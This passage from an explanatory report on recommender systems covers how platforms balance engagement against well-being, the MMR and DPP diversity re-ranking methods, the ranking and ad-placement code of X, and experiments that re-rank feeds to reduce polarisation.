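Only cases where health and retention conflict can show whether health is an end or just a means to retention. YouTube's change to tabloid-style videos isn't such a case, because watch time eventually rose. Gamba and colleagues cite a report that YouTube introduced its integrity systems under regulatory pressure and designed them to limit their effect on watch time. If that is right, YouTube pursued integrity only as far as it could without losing much watch time.

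Instagram's record is more ambiguous. In August 2026 its head, Adam Mosseri, testified that fewer teenagers than he had hoped used a 2021 feature for regulating their time on the app, and that he wished it had been fixed sooner (NPR, *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta*, 2026). Low uptake could mean the company gave the feature little priority, or that it tried sincerely but designed the feature badly.

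### Four ways to combine two goals

Once a company has set its goals, engineers need a rule for choosing between rankings that serve those goals to different degrees. The simplest rule is a weighted sum. X's formula applies one to predicted actions, and a weighted sum can also combine the interests of different people.

Franck and Peitz give an example from shopping. If an offer is worth *v* to the buyer, has a price of *p* and costs the seller *c* to supply, the buyer gains *v* − *p* and the seller gains *p* − *c*. With a weight of *λ* on buyers and 1 − *λ* on sellers, the score is

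λ(v − p) + (1 − λ)(p − c)

If *c* is the same for every offer, this puts the offers in the same order as

v − αp, where α = 2 − 1/λ

When only buyers' gains count, *λ* and *α* are both 1, and the site ranks offers by what the buyer gains. With equal weights, *α* is 0 and price doesn't affect the ranking, because each extra pound for the seller is a pound less for the buyer. Suppose one pair of headphones is worth £60 to a shopper and costs £50, while another is worth £50 and costs £30. The first pair ranks higher with equal weights, but the second does if buyers get a weight above two-thirds. Under these assumptions, a shop that ranks purely by how well products match the customer's taste gives sellers' gains as much weight as buyers', even if it means to favour the customer.

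Some good compromises can never win under a weighted sum. Suppose a team can choose between three rankings, which score as follows on engagement and quality:

- Ranking A: (10, 0)
- Ranking B: (0, 10)
- Ranking C: (4, 4)

All three are Pareto points, meaning that no other available ranking does better on one goal without doing worse on the other. *HiMARS* (2026), a paper about balancing accuracy with diversity, calls the set of all such rankings the Pareto set and their scores the Pareto frontier. Choosing from the Pareto set avoids needlessly bad rankings, but it doesn't determine which of the remaining ones to pick.

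With a weight of *w* on engagement and 1 − *w* on quality, A scores 10*w*, B scores 10(1 − *w*), and C scores 4 whatever *w* is. Either A or B always scores at least 5, so C never wins. Other rules give different results:

| Method | Rule | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Maximise *w* × engagement + (1 − *w*) × quality | A if *w* is above 0.5, B if it is below |
| Constraint | Maximise engagement with quality at least 3 | C |
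| Guardrail | Maximise engagement, but don't let quality fall by more than 1 from its present level | Whichever ranking is already in use |
| Strict priority | Maximise quality, and use engagement only to break ties | B |

A weighted sum trades engagement against quality at a fixed rate, so enough engagement can make up for any loss of quality. Under the constraint, no amount of engagement can make up for a quality of 2, but quality above 3 brings no further advantage. The choice of limit matters as much as the choice of a weight would, since raising the limit from 3 to 5 changes the choice from C to B. A guardrail, which limits how far quality may fall, favours the status quo. If the company already uses A, the guardrail gives no protection because quality is already at zero. Many eligibility rules work like strict priorities, since a post they bar stays barred however many likes it is predicted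 to get.

The company could beat C's averages on both goals by giving A to half its users and B to the other half, which would average (5, 5). A team that looks only at averages should prefer this mixture. But half the users would get a feed with no quality, which the constraint forbids if it applies to each person's feed. Whether a good average can justify a bad feed for some people is a moral question, and a team answers it when it chooses the method, perhaps before anyone has discussed weights.

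Some choices involve no trade-off. In 2020 Facebook and Instagram gave some users a mostly chronological feed for three months. Time spent fell by 20 per cent on Facebook and 10 per cent on Instagram, while the share of views going to untrustworthy sources rose by 70 and 20 per cent respectively. The normal ranking did better on both metrics, so the chronological feed was not on the frontier. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the normal ranking already included quality signals, so the result does not show that ranking for engagement alone beats a chronological feed. The chronological feed might be on the frontier if a third metric were added, such as users' control over whose posts they see.

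Stray and colleagues describe Bayesian optimisation, which runs experiments automatically to find better weights. Before using it, somebody has to decide what counts as better, for example whether a feed is an improvement if people view more items but spend less time and report lower satisfaction. Long-term retention is a difficult goal to use because experiments on it have to be large and long, so a platform can try only a few combinations of weights. Ordinary usage records cover far more behaviour, but people who reply often, for example, may differ from other users in ways that also affect whether they return.

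### From a goal to a launch

Stray and colleagues draw on public documents and their experience at several platforms to set out seven steps for building a value into a large recommender. Their example is a news service that wants readers to understand several political perspectives.

1. The team researches unintended consequences, such as readers rejecting the views of the other side more firmly after seeing them.
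2. It develops a metric. Paid raters might judge whether a set of articles includes constructive contributions from several perspectives, and engineers train a model to predict their judgements.
3. It considers different designs, such as adding links to other viewpoints beneath each article or changing the ranking.
4. It builds the chosen design.
5. It tests the change on stored data and then in an A/B test, and argues for it within the company if other metrics fall.
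6. It sets guardrails so that later changes by other teams don't undo the improvement.
7. It monitors the diversity of the feed and also whether readers have become more tolerant, which was the point of the project.

The metric can rise without advancing the value it is meant to measure, for instance if readers scroll past every article from the other side. This would show up only in the last step, which takes the longest.

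How long a company waits before judging a change also affects which goals succeed. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels at which a platform can be said to maximise something. The highest level is company goals, such as revenue and daily users. The second is team goals for six to twelve months, which teams check against users who did not receive their new features. The third is decisions to launch a feature, which rely on experiments that typically last one or two weeks. The lowest is the ranking formula, with its predictions for each post.

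YouTube's change to tabloid-style videos was still reducing watch time in its third week, so a two-week test that counted only watch time would probably have rejected it. Facebook's removal of quality terms looked like a success after a month. A company that relies on short tests therefore gives short-term results more weight than long-term ones, even if its stated goal is long-term retention.

Guardrails have a similar weakness. If each launch is allowed to lower a quality metric by 1 per cent, twenty launches in a row that use the full allowance will lower it by about 18 per cent without any team breaking the rule. Measuring every change against a fixed starting level would prevent this, but then the first few teams might use up the whole allowance.

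When a change improves one metric and worsens another, people inside the company negotiate the trade-off, according to Stray and colleagues. Their seven steps begin only after somebody has decided to prioritize a value, and they call the lack of an agreed process for that decision a major open problem. Cunningham observes in *Ranking by Engagement* that individual teams often have targets for short-run engagement, so the negotiators may also start with unequal incentives.

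Senior executives can decide which goals take priority, either directly or through the culture they create. In August 2026 a former Meta engineering director testified that Mark Zuckerberg had encouraged growth over child safety, according to Claims Journal's *Zuckerberg Encouraged Growth Over Child Safety, Ex-Meta Executive Testifies at Trial* (2026). Four states brought the case, and Meta denies the accusations.

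People outside the company rarely take part, though they can. Stray and colleagues describe a system that matched surplus supermarket food with volunteer drivers and food banks. Representatives of the groups involved helped define its ranking formula. This would be much harder for a social network with a billion users who disagree about what the feed is for, but a panel of users could at least choose between a few rankings on the frontier.

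### A reminder to go to sleep

A field experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms shows how a change made for one goal can work against that goal. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) examines a campaign to reduce late-night use. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded videos, mostly under thirty seconds long, gently telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. The platform presented the campaign as social responsibility, but it also had a commercial reason for concern, because tired users might eventually leave.

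The experiment ran from 29 April to 6 May 2022. The platform randomly assigned 10 per cent of its users to the treatment group and added a constant, *b*, to the scores of the reminder videos when those users opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m.:

score = f(user, video, context) + b

The boost ended for each user once a reminder appeared in their feed, so it changed at most one of the roughly 400 videos the platform served an average user each day. Luo and colleagues analysed 100,000 users from each group, all active on the first day. About 18 per cent of the treatment group received a reminder, compared with 2 per cent of the control group.

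During the campaign, late-night use was 14.75 per cent higher in the treatment group, and total use was 2.18 per cent higher. If the whole difference came from the extra people who received a reminder because of the boost, their late-night use rose by about 93 per cent, a large effect for one short clip. After the campaign, total use stayed about 1 per cent higher for six weeks, and late-night use was still 3.6 per cent higher in the eighth week.

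Luo and colleagues attribute this to the recommender learning about its users from the reminders. The system had been showing some people too little celebrity material to detect that they liked it. When they watched the reminders, the model learned from their reactions and changed its later recommendations. In Franck and Peitz's terms, a campaign for users' welfare had accidentally served the objective of learning their preferences.

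Several results support this account. Treated users who never opened the app late at night did not change their behaviour, and no group changed how much it watched live streams, which the feed's ranking doesn't control. After the campaign, categories that fans of celebrity videos also tended to see, such as games and anime, made up a larger share of the treatment group's recommendations, while books and current affairs made up a smaller share. The change also lasted longer than it should have if the reminders had only put people in the mood for celebrities.

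The evidence for the mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the effect. The feed's composition changed only slightly; games, for example, rose from 3.92 per cent of recommended videos to about 4.07 per cent. People also became more likely to watch what the system recommended. Luo and colleagues suggest that this is because it got better at choosing videos within each category, but they didn't observe that improvement directly. They also expected the largest shift towards celebrity videos among users who had previously seen a moderate number of them. The estimates fit that pattern, but the differences between groups are not statistically significant. They concede that they can't fully rule out a general advertising effect, in which the celebrities made people fonder of the whole platform.

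The campaign failed at its stated aim, whatever the mechanism. The platform added one term for rest to a system whose other weights served its business goals and whose models kept learning from everything people watched. Engineers might have done better by reducing the weight on viewing time after 1 a.m. or keeping reactions to the reminders out of the training data, though the experiment tested neither. A guardrail on late-night use would have caught the problem in the first week, even though the campaign would have looked successful judged by how many people saw a reminder.

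The study measured time on the app, not sleep or well-being, so it can't show how much harm the extra use did. Luo and colleagues also suggest that platforms could run similar campaigns deliberately to learn what users like, though they acknowledge that this conflicts with the original purpose. A company whose revenue depends on viewing time would have to decide in advance which result it wanted, because the same 14.75 per cent would be a failure for its well-being team but a success for its growth team.

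## Re-ranking: shaping the list as a whole

A ranking score measures one item at a time, so it doesn't account for repetition, however many objectives it combines. If a football fan's six highest-scoring posts all show the same goal, each score may be right for that clip alone, but the last four clips are tedious after the first two.

Balance is also a property of a list, because it depends on the mix of posts, such as how much of a feed is about politics. Fair exposure, meaning a reasonable share of attention for each creator, has to be judged across many lists, because a singer missing from one listener's feed may appear in thousands of others. Stray and colleagues argue that designers must consider how even a system built purely for entertainment divides attention among artists. They also warn that a job recommender may discriminate if it doesn't account for how openings are distributed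 across legally protected groups.

### Variety of topic, source and viewpoint

A list can be varied in one respect and uniform in another, as these invented sets of six articles show.

| List | Topics | Sources | Viewpoints on rent control |
|---|---|---|---|
| One newspaper's articles on sport, food, film, travel, science and gardening | Six | One | None |
| Six newspapers' editorials in favour of rent control | One | Six | One |
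| One newspaper's debate on rent control, three articles on each side | One | One | Two |

Most diversity methods measure how similar two items are by comparing their vectors, so the data behind the vectors determine what kind of variety the user gets. For example, articles for and against rent control use similar words. If the vectors come from the text, a diversity method may treat these articles as near-duplicates and drop one side. Vectors learned from readers' behaviour may keep the two sides apart if different people read each side's articles. A designer who wants several viewpoints needs labels for what each article argues, like those researchers use to re-rank feeds for social values.

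Counting sources can miss repetition, because ten accounts can post the same picture. In December 2026 Mick found a rule in X's code that would show only the best-scoring copy, but X had it switched off.

### Maximal marginal relevance

A widely used method comes from text search. Carbonell and Goldstein (1998), in *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries*, combined an item's relevance with how much it adds to what the reader already has. Maximal marginal relevance builds a list one item at a time, each time choosing the item *i* with the highest

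λ × s(i) − (1 − λ) × max sim(i, j)

Here s(i) is the item's relevance score, sim(i, j) is its similarity to an item *j* already in the list, and the maximum is its similarity to the closest of those items. The trade-off λ runs from 0 to 1. At 1 the list keeps its original order, and lower values penalise repetition more.

Suppose the first item is already in place and two others compete to come next.

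| | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance score | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Similarity to the first item | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Result at λ = 0.65 | 0.5525 − 0.315 = 0.2375 | 0.39 − 0.035 = **0.355** |
| Result at λ = 0.9 | 0.765 − 0.09 = **0.675** | 0.54 − 0.01 = 0.53 |

The re-ranker picks item 3 at 0.65 and item 2 at 0.9. The choice switches at about 0.76, where item 2's higher relevance offsets its greater similarity.

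### Determinantal point processes

Maximal marginal relevance compares a new item only with the most similar item in the list. A determinantal point process considers all the similarities together. A common version looks for the set of items with the highest

θ × (sum of scores) + (1 − θ) × log det(S)

where θ is the trade-off and S is a square table of the similarities between the chosen items. The determinant, det(S), is 1 if the items are entirely unrelated and falls towards 0 as they overlap. For two items it equals 1 − sim². The logarithm turns a small determinant into a large penalty.

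In the example above, this method also picks item 3 at a trade-off of 0.65 and item 2 at 0.9, but it switches between them at about 0.87 instead of 0.76. The same setting can therefore have different effects in different systems.

The two methods also treat items that mix subjects differently. Suppose a list already contains the match report and the bread recipe from the retrieval example, and the next candidate is the guide to food at football grounds. Its similarity to the match report is about 0.77, so maximal marginal relevance applies a moderate penalty. But with only two numbers per vector, the guide's vector is a combination of the other two, so the determinant is zero and the determinantal point process never picks it. Real vectors have many more numbers, which makes the effect milder. It is debatable whether the guide is redundant, since someone who likes both subjects might enjoy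 it most.

There are too many possible sets to check them all, so engineers repeatedly add whichever item improves the total most. *Fast Greedy MAP Inference for Determinantal Point Process to Improve Recommendation Diversity* (Chen, 2018) made this much faster by reusing earlier calculations at each step. Choosing N items from M candidates takes on the order of N²M basic steps, or about 375,000 for 50 posts from 150. A variant discourages similarity only among items close together in the list, which suits long feeds, where users are unlikely to mind two cookery videos forty places apart.

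### Calibration to a user's interests

Some users want a list that reflects all their interests in roughly the right proportions, rather than one with maximum variety. In 2018, Harald Steck of Netflix proposed a way to do this, which he called calibration. If 70 per cent of what someone watched was romance and 30 per cent was action, a calibrated list of ten films has about seven romances and three action films. Ranking by score alone can produce ten romances, because each romance may be slightly more likely to appeal than any action film.

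Steck's method chooses the list with the highest

(1 − λ) × (sum of scores) − λ × Σ p(g) log(p(g) / q(g))

where p(g) is genre *g*'s share of the user's history, q(g) is its share of the list, and here a higher λ gives calibration more weight. The sum, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the proportions match. To avoid dividing by zero when a genre is missing, the method mixes a little of the history into q(g).

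Using natural logarithms and a 1 per cent mixture, the divergence is 1.13 for ten romances and 0.15 for nine romances and one action film. The first action film removes most of the penalty, so the method strongly protects a smaller interest from disappearing altogether but enforces its exact share less strictly.

Calibration measures variety only in the categories it is given, and only relative to the user's history. Someone who has watched only romance will therefore be recommended only romance. That history also reflects earlier recommendations, so a calibrated list can preserve a narrow taste that the recommender helped to create.

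### Exposure for creators

Creators care where they appear in a list as well as whether they appear, because people give less attention to items further down. In 2018, Ashudeep Singh and Thorsten Joachims expressed this concern as a constraint on rankings. A common estimate of the attention at position *j* is 1/log₂(1 + j), which gives 1 for the top place, 0.63 for the second and 0.36 for the sixth.

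In an example similar to theirs, a system ranks six job applicants by relevance score. Three from group A score 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and three from group B score 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. Group A's average exposure is 0.71 and group B's is 0.39, a difference of about 80 per cent, although their average relevance differs by only about 4 per cent.

Singh and Joachims replace the fixed order with probabilities. If Pᵢⱼ is the chance that item *i* appears in position *j*, and vⱼ is the attention at that position, the item's expected exposure is

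Σⱼ Pᵢⱼvⱼ

The software finds the probabilities that maximize total relevance, weighted by attention, while meeting a fairness constraint. One constraint gives both groups equal average exposure. Another makes exposure proportional to relevance, which in the example gives group A about 0.56 and group B about 0.54. The system then draws a different order for each request, so each group's exposure averages out to its intended share over many requests, although no single ranking gives the groups equal exposure.

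Choosing between these constraints is a moral decision. Equal exposure ignores differences in relevance, while proportional exposure relies on the scores being a fair measure of merit, and they may not be if the model learned from biased hiring decisions.

Users also lose interest at different rates. Zhang and colleagues predict where a particular user will leave a list, accounting for both waning interest and chance interruptions. Suppose one list of six videos has scores of 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 4, and another has 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1. The first list has the higher total, 9 against 8. But if half of users leave after two videos and the rest watch all six, the first list delivers an average of 5.5 per user and the second delivers 6. The method outperformed the methods it was compared with in A/B tests on Kuaishou. It also means a creator whose video comes last may get almost no attention from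 users who tend to leave early.

### X's adjustments after the weighted sum

JOPR found five adjustments to the weighted sum in X's August 2026 code. Two of them work on one post at a time and could have been part of relevance scoring. If a post's negative terms outweigh its positive ones, the software compresses its score into a narrow band just above zero, below the scores of all other posts. It also multiplies the scores of out-of-network posts, and of replies and reposts from accounts the user follows, by 0.75. X therefore lowers the scores of replies, although it raises the scores of posts that are likely to attract them.

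The adjustment for repeated authors does depend on the rest of the list. Bessi (2026), in *xAI*, a newsletter article about the May release, gives the formula for the multiplier:

(1 − f) × dᵏ + f

where *k* is the number of higher-scoring posts by the same author, *d* is the rate of decay and *f* is the floor. Antipov reports August settings of 0.5 for *d* and 0.25 for *f*.

| Author's post | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Much later |
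|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier | 1 | 0.625 | 0.4375 | 0.344 | 0.297 | Close to 0.25 |

Suppose a friend has written several original posts that each score 0.10, and a stranger's post scores 0.06, which the 0.75 multiplier reduces to 0.045. The friend's second post, reduced to 0.0625, stays ahead of the stranger's, but the third, reduced to 0.044, falls just behind. The rule shows the user a wider range of authors, but it also penalises a reporter who posts ten separate updates from a flood.

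X's boost for small authors can lift one recent post to around slot 15 or 16. In August, a post qualified only if its author had fewer than 1,000 followers and the post had fewer than 1,000 views. Some of the settings varied between experimental groups. Unlike an exposure constraint, the boost doesn't guarantee any author a particular amount of attention, and a user who stops after ten posts won't reach the boosted post.

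By December, according to Mick, the limit was 50,000 followers, and early likes helped decide which new post X would try around slot 16. The post also had to be in a language the user could read. The higher limit helps many more authors, but if each feed still has only one such slot, an author with 30 followers may have to compete for it with one who has 40,000.

Reading the formulas without their settings can be misleading. X has a separate out-of-network multiplier for new users. Bessi concluded from the May code that it showed them more posts from strangers, because they follow too few accounts to fill a feed. JOPR found an optional multiplier of 0.00001 in the August code, off by default, that would almost eliminate strangers' posts from a new user's feed.

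The last adjustment is a determinantal point process with its trade-off set at 0.65, where 1 would favour scores alone. In May it was still behind an experimental switch. The balance between relevance and diversity depends on the scale of the scores, so a setting of 0.65 doesn't necessarily favour relevance by almost two to one. The two example posts in the section on relevance scoring differed by only 0.027. Unless X rescales the scores first, even a modest similarity would outweigh a difference that small in the formula above.

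Accounts of the final order differ. Antipov writes that the software rearranges posts so that adjacent posts are less alike. JOPR found that the software uses this process to choose a varied set of posts, then sorts them by their original scores. If JOPR is right, two similar posts can still appear next to each other when both are chosen. Separately, X keeps only the highest-scoring post from each conversation.

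### Making room for advertisements

X's software for placing advertisements can change the order again. It gives each post a brand-safety rating, and a post that quotes another takes the worse of the two ratings. Bessi describes two ways to use these ratings. The first keeps the posts in order and places advertisements only between two posts rated safe. The second, which matches JOPR's description of the August default, rearranges the posts to put safe ones next to each other and so create more of these gaps.

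Suppose the ranking is A, B, C, D, and only B is unsafe for brands. The rearranging version puts one advertisement between the two highest-ranked safe posts and moves the other posts below them. The user sees A, the advertisement, C, B and D. B now appears below C, even though the model predicted that the user would prefer B.

This version also limits the number of advertisements to the smallest of three figures: the number available, the number of posts divided by the desired spacing, and half the number of safe posts. A feed of 35 posts with a spacing of three has room for 11 advertisements, but if only ten posts are safe, it can carry at most five. X therefore earns less from a feed with many risky posts, which gives it a commercial reason to rank safe posts higher.

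Advertisers can also name accounts and keywords to avoid, and the software drops an advertisement that would appear beside a matching post. Suggestions of accounts to follow have a fixed place in slot 6, and when X runs a survey about the feed, it goes in slot 12.

### Whom variety serves

Diversity has produced measurable commercial gains. In a four-week A/B test on a film service, reported in Chen's paper, a determinantal point process raised the number of titles watched by about 1.3 per cent and viewing time by about 1.5 per cent compared with ranking by score alone. Maximal marginal relevance raised both by a little under 1 per cent. Wilhelm, Ramanathan and Gillenwater (2018), in *Practical Diversified Recommendations on YouTube with Determinantal Point Processes*, reported substantial short-term and long-term increases in engagement. They considered the usual rules of thumb poor models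 of how much variety users want; X's multiplier for repeated authors is one such rule.

These results show that people watch more when a feed is less repetitive, which could be good or bad for them. In the simplified model of users with inconsistent preferences, variety might raise *q*, the chance that the next item is worthwhile. But it might also raise *p*, the chance that someone keeps watching on impulse after the worthwhile items have run out, because boredom is one reason people stop watching and variety delays it. A 1.5 per cent rise in viewing time is compatible with either explanation. Asking users afterwards whether the time was well spent would help to distinguish them, as would letting users control the variety and seeing what they choose.

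A company that adjusts variety to maximise engagement will favour the kinds of variety users enjoy. Moving from football to cooking keeps people entertained, but Milli and colleagues found that Twitter users mostly didn't want more posts from their political opponents. An A/B test on viewing time could therefore lead to a feed with many topics and few opposing views. Stray and colleagues list diversity under public discourse rather than usefulness, which suggests that some of its benefits go to society and may not show up in individual viewing time.

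Pass Culture, a French public scheme that gives young people credit to spend on things such as books and concerts, wants varied recommendations to broaden its users' cultural habits. Ibrahim, Bederina and colleagues (2025) studied personalised re-ranking as a way to do this in *Diversified recommendations of cultural activities with personalized determinantal point processes*. They describe diversifying recommendations without harming core business metrics as a significant challenge. But if a teenager who usually buys manga spends the credit on a first theatre ticket and books nothing else that month, the scheme has achieved its purpose, even though an engagement metric might fall.

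## Experiments that re-rank feeds for stated values

Researchers who want to test a different goal for a social media feed can reorder the feed after the platform has delivered it, if the user agrees. They usually can't run the test on the platform itself, because they can't change X's weights or Facebook's retrieval model.

Researchers re-rank feeds in these experiments with a browser extension, a small program that the participant adds to Chrome or a similar browser. When the participant opens the site, the extension intercepts the posts and sends them to the researchers' server, which returns them in a new order. A EurekAlert! news release about one such experiment compares the extension to an ad blocker. The extension needs no cooperation from the platform, but it works only on websites, not in the phone apps where people do most of their scrolling.

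Outsiders also know less than the platform does. In *Personal-Agent Mediated Recommendation with Cross-Platform User History*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had language models revise a simulated platform's ranking of 50 items. The models were given each person's history on other services, but not the data about other users that had shaped the ranking. Even strong commercial models sometimes moved the item the person went on to choose into the top ten and sometimes pushed it out.

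### From labels to a new order

In most of these experiments, a language model labels how strongly each post expresses certain values or attitudes. The software then sorts the posts by a weighted sum of these labels, as X does with predicted actions. If a user gives caring a weight of 2 and power a weight of −1, a post thanking nurses, labelled 0.9 for caring and 0.1 for power, scores 1.7. A boast about a company takeover, labelled 0 for caring and 0.8 for power, scores −0.8 and moves down the feed.

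### Hostile posts on X in 2024

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) used a browser extension to study affective polarisation, which is dislike of people in the other party rather than disagreement with their policies. Its participants were American X users recruited during the 2024 presidential campaign. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including support for partisan violence, opposition to bipartisan cooperation and biased judgement of politicised facts. Posts that expressed at least four counted as hostile.

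The researchers ran two experiments side by side, each with its own control group. One moved hostile posts down the feed, and the other moved them up. After three days with no changes, the re-ranking lasted a week. Participants rated their warmth towards the other party from 0 to 100, both in short surveys within the feed and in a longer one afterwards. An earlier version of the paper, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, gives these results:

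| | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts moved up |
|---|---|---|
| People who finished | 727 | 529 |
| Posts moved per person per day, on average | 85 | 11 |
| Exposure to hostile posts, against control | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, afterwards | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| Warmth towards the other party, in the feed | +3.24 | −2.56 |
| Anger, in the feed (0 to 100) | −5.05 | +5.13 |

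The effects on warmth were similar for Democrats and Republicans. The effects on anger and sadness had disappeared by the final survey. In *Down-ranking polarizing content lowers emotional temperature on social media*, Piccardi stresses that the extension removed no posts and only made people scroll further to reach the hostile ones. But people saw 91 per cent fewer hostile posts, so few can have scrolled that far.

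Because the researchers assigned people to groups at random, this is good evidence that hostile posts affect how people feel about the other party. The size of the effect is less certain. The 95 per cent confidence interval for moving posts down runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be close to zero or nearly double the estimate. If every hostile post did equal harm, a 91 per cent cut should also have had about four times the effect of a 23 per cent increase, which is hard to reconcile with the results. According to ScienceBlog's *Algorithms Can Pull Us Apart*, the posts that the extension moved up were especially hostile, which may explain part of the difference, and the intervals are wide enough that chance could explain the rest.

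Two outside experts praised the study in Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation* (2025), but both warned against generalising from it. Daniel Gayo Avello noted that it covered only people who used X on the web and were willing to have their feeds altered. Walter Quattrociocchi pointed to the heated election and to participants' heavily political feeds, since the researchers had turned away anyone whose feed was less than 5 per cent political. He also suggested that earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram had found no effect on polarisation because they changed which political sides people saw, or how recent the posts were, whereas this one targeted hostility itself.

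### Feeds ranked by the user's own values

Unlike Piccardi and colleagues, who chose the goal for everyone, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let each user choose it in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*. Each user's feed was ranked using weights on the 19 values from Schwartz's scheme, which Epstein and colleagues also used to study X's amplification. In an experiment with 141 people, the software set the weights from their questionnaire answers. In another with 250 people, participants adjusted the weights themselves and watched the feed change. Participants then saw their own X feed in two unlabelled orders, one ranked by their values and one by X, and had to say which was which.

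People could tell the two feeds apart, but this became harder as they combined more values, until the difficulty levelled off. This is probably because a feed ranked only for caring is full of kindness, while one ranked for caring, novelty and achievement together contains a mix of content, as an ordinary feed does. A system with 19 controls may therefore give users less noticeable control than one with three.

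Across 188 re-ranked feeds, the new order was almost unrelated to X's. The average Kendall's tau, which is the share of post pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, was 0.06. This means the rankings agreed on about 53 per cent of pairs. A random shuffle would also score close to zero, so this figure alone doesn't show that the new order reflected anyone's values. Better evidence is that people could recognise the re-ranked feeds, though this doesn't show that they preferred them or would want to use them for a month.

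### The echo-chamber objection

A feed that promotes a person's own values may become a value echo chamber of the kind Epstein warned about. Bernstein, who was senior author on both this study and Epstein's, told Stanford HAI that feeds should neither favour confrontation nor "obsequiously feed us only content we agree with". That aim is sensible, but a formula that rewards only the user's chosen values contains no term to promote it.

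Ranking a feed by values may exclude opposing views less than ranking it by opinions. People on both sides of an argument about immigration can write posts that express caring, so a feed ranked for caring could include both. A feed ranked for tradition would probably lean towards one party. Users could also ask for tolerance, which is on Schwartz's list of values, but this could bring them posts that praise tolerance rather than posts by people they disagree with.

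What people ask for may also depend on whom the feed is for. In the study by Kim and colleagues, young adults who designed a feed for an imaginary person prioritized trustworthiness and diversity. In the study by Milli and colleagues, people said which tweets they themselves wanted, and the resulting ranking dropped posts from their political opponents. The two tasks differed in other ways, but a platform might get more varied feeds by asking users what a good feed would contain than by asking whether they want more posts like the one they just saw.

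In *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*, Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) tested whether personalisation narrows what a re-ranker promotes. They used YouTube viewing records from 97 Americans, divided into 9,848 overlapping sessions. For each session, they gave a language model summaries of ten videos the person had watched and 30 that YouTube then recommended, and had it reorder the 30. With one prompt, they instructed the model only to match the person's history. With another, they also instructed it to include a wider range of topics and political views and to rank conspiratorial or extreme videos lower.

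With the first prompt, the new lists matched people's interests better than YouTube's did but were politically narrower. For people who had already watched conspiratorial or extreme videos, two of the three language models also moved more of that material up. The third didn't when given the same prompt, apparently because of safeguards from its training. Replacing one language model with another can therefore change what a feed promotes even if the prompt stays the same.

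The second prompt made conspiratorial and extreme videos less prominent with all three models. Its lists were less relevant than the first prompt's but more relevant than YouTube's. Here "relevant" means close to what the person watched next or had recently watched, which is only part of what YouTube aims for. Nobody saw the re-ranked lists, so the study can't show whether people would have watched different videos or changed their views.

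### Bridging

Bernstein and Epstein's team suggested another remedy, called bridging, which favours posts liked by people who usually disagree with each other. Suppose 60 per cent of Democrats and 4 per cent of Republicans like post A, while 30 per cent of Democrats and 28 per cent of Republicans like post B. With equal numbers of readers from each party, A has the higher average approval, at 32 per cent to B's 29. A simple bridging score multiplies the two parties' rates, which ranks B higher, at 0.084 to A's 0.024. X's Community Notes, which adds users' corrections to misleading posts, uses a more elaborate version of this idea to decide which notes to display.

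Bridging can penalise unwelcome truths, since an accurate report of one party's corruption may please only the other party. Its defenders say they don't want to suppress conflict. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, describe their goal as turning destructive conflict into constructive conflict. Whether a ranker does that depends on how it identifies bridging posts. The rankers they tested estimated whether a post was bridging from its text instead of counting approval from both sides.

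The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2024) announced a competition for new ranking algorithms, with $60,000 in prizes. It put the cost of recruiting and paying enough people to test one algorithm at about $50,000. Expert judges helped select three entries, and the organisers added two rankers of their own, built on classifiers from Jigsaw, a unit of Google. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension applied these five rankers to the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of American volunteers. The sample, including the control group, was 9,386 people.

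| Ranker | What it did | Effect on polarisation (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, moral outrage and similar material | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones where liberals or conservatives took an unexpected side | Not significant |
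| Diverse Approval | Replaced posts on political and social issues with ones a language model expected average Democrats and Republicans both to like | Not significant |
| Add News | Added stories from 95 credible outlets of varied politics, up to 15 per cent of the feed | −0.044 |

On average, the five rankers reduced polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 51st. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by 1.5 degrees. General trust in other people rose slightly. The researchers found no effect on well-being, empathy between the parties or support for political violence. Add News was mainly meant to improve people's knowledge of the news, but it did not measurably do so.

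The evidence for the polarisation effect is only suggestive. The effect was significant at the usual 5 per cent level, but polarisation was one of ten main outcomes that the researchers had registered in advance. If there were no real effects and the outcomes were independent, at least one of the ten would still reach significance about 40 per cent of the time. All five estimates did point in the same direction, though, and the general finding agrees with that of Piccardi and colleagues. Also, only 3,739 of the roughly 17,000 people who installed the extension answered the last survey. Stray and colleagues found no sign that dropout differed between the groups, which supports the comparison between them, but the results still come from unusually patient users.

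### Time spent and small effects

Participants in the challenge spent about 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook than the control group and 12 fewer on Reddit, but 19 more on X. The researchers conclude that a platform isn't necessarily on the Pareto frontier between business and social goals, so it may be able to improve on one without losing on the other. However, they measured only computer use, so people could have made up the difference on their phones. In the blog post *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team says it doesn't know why X differed from the other two.

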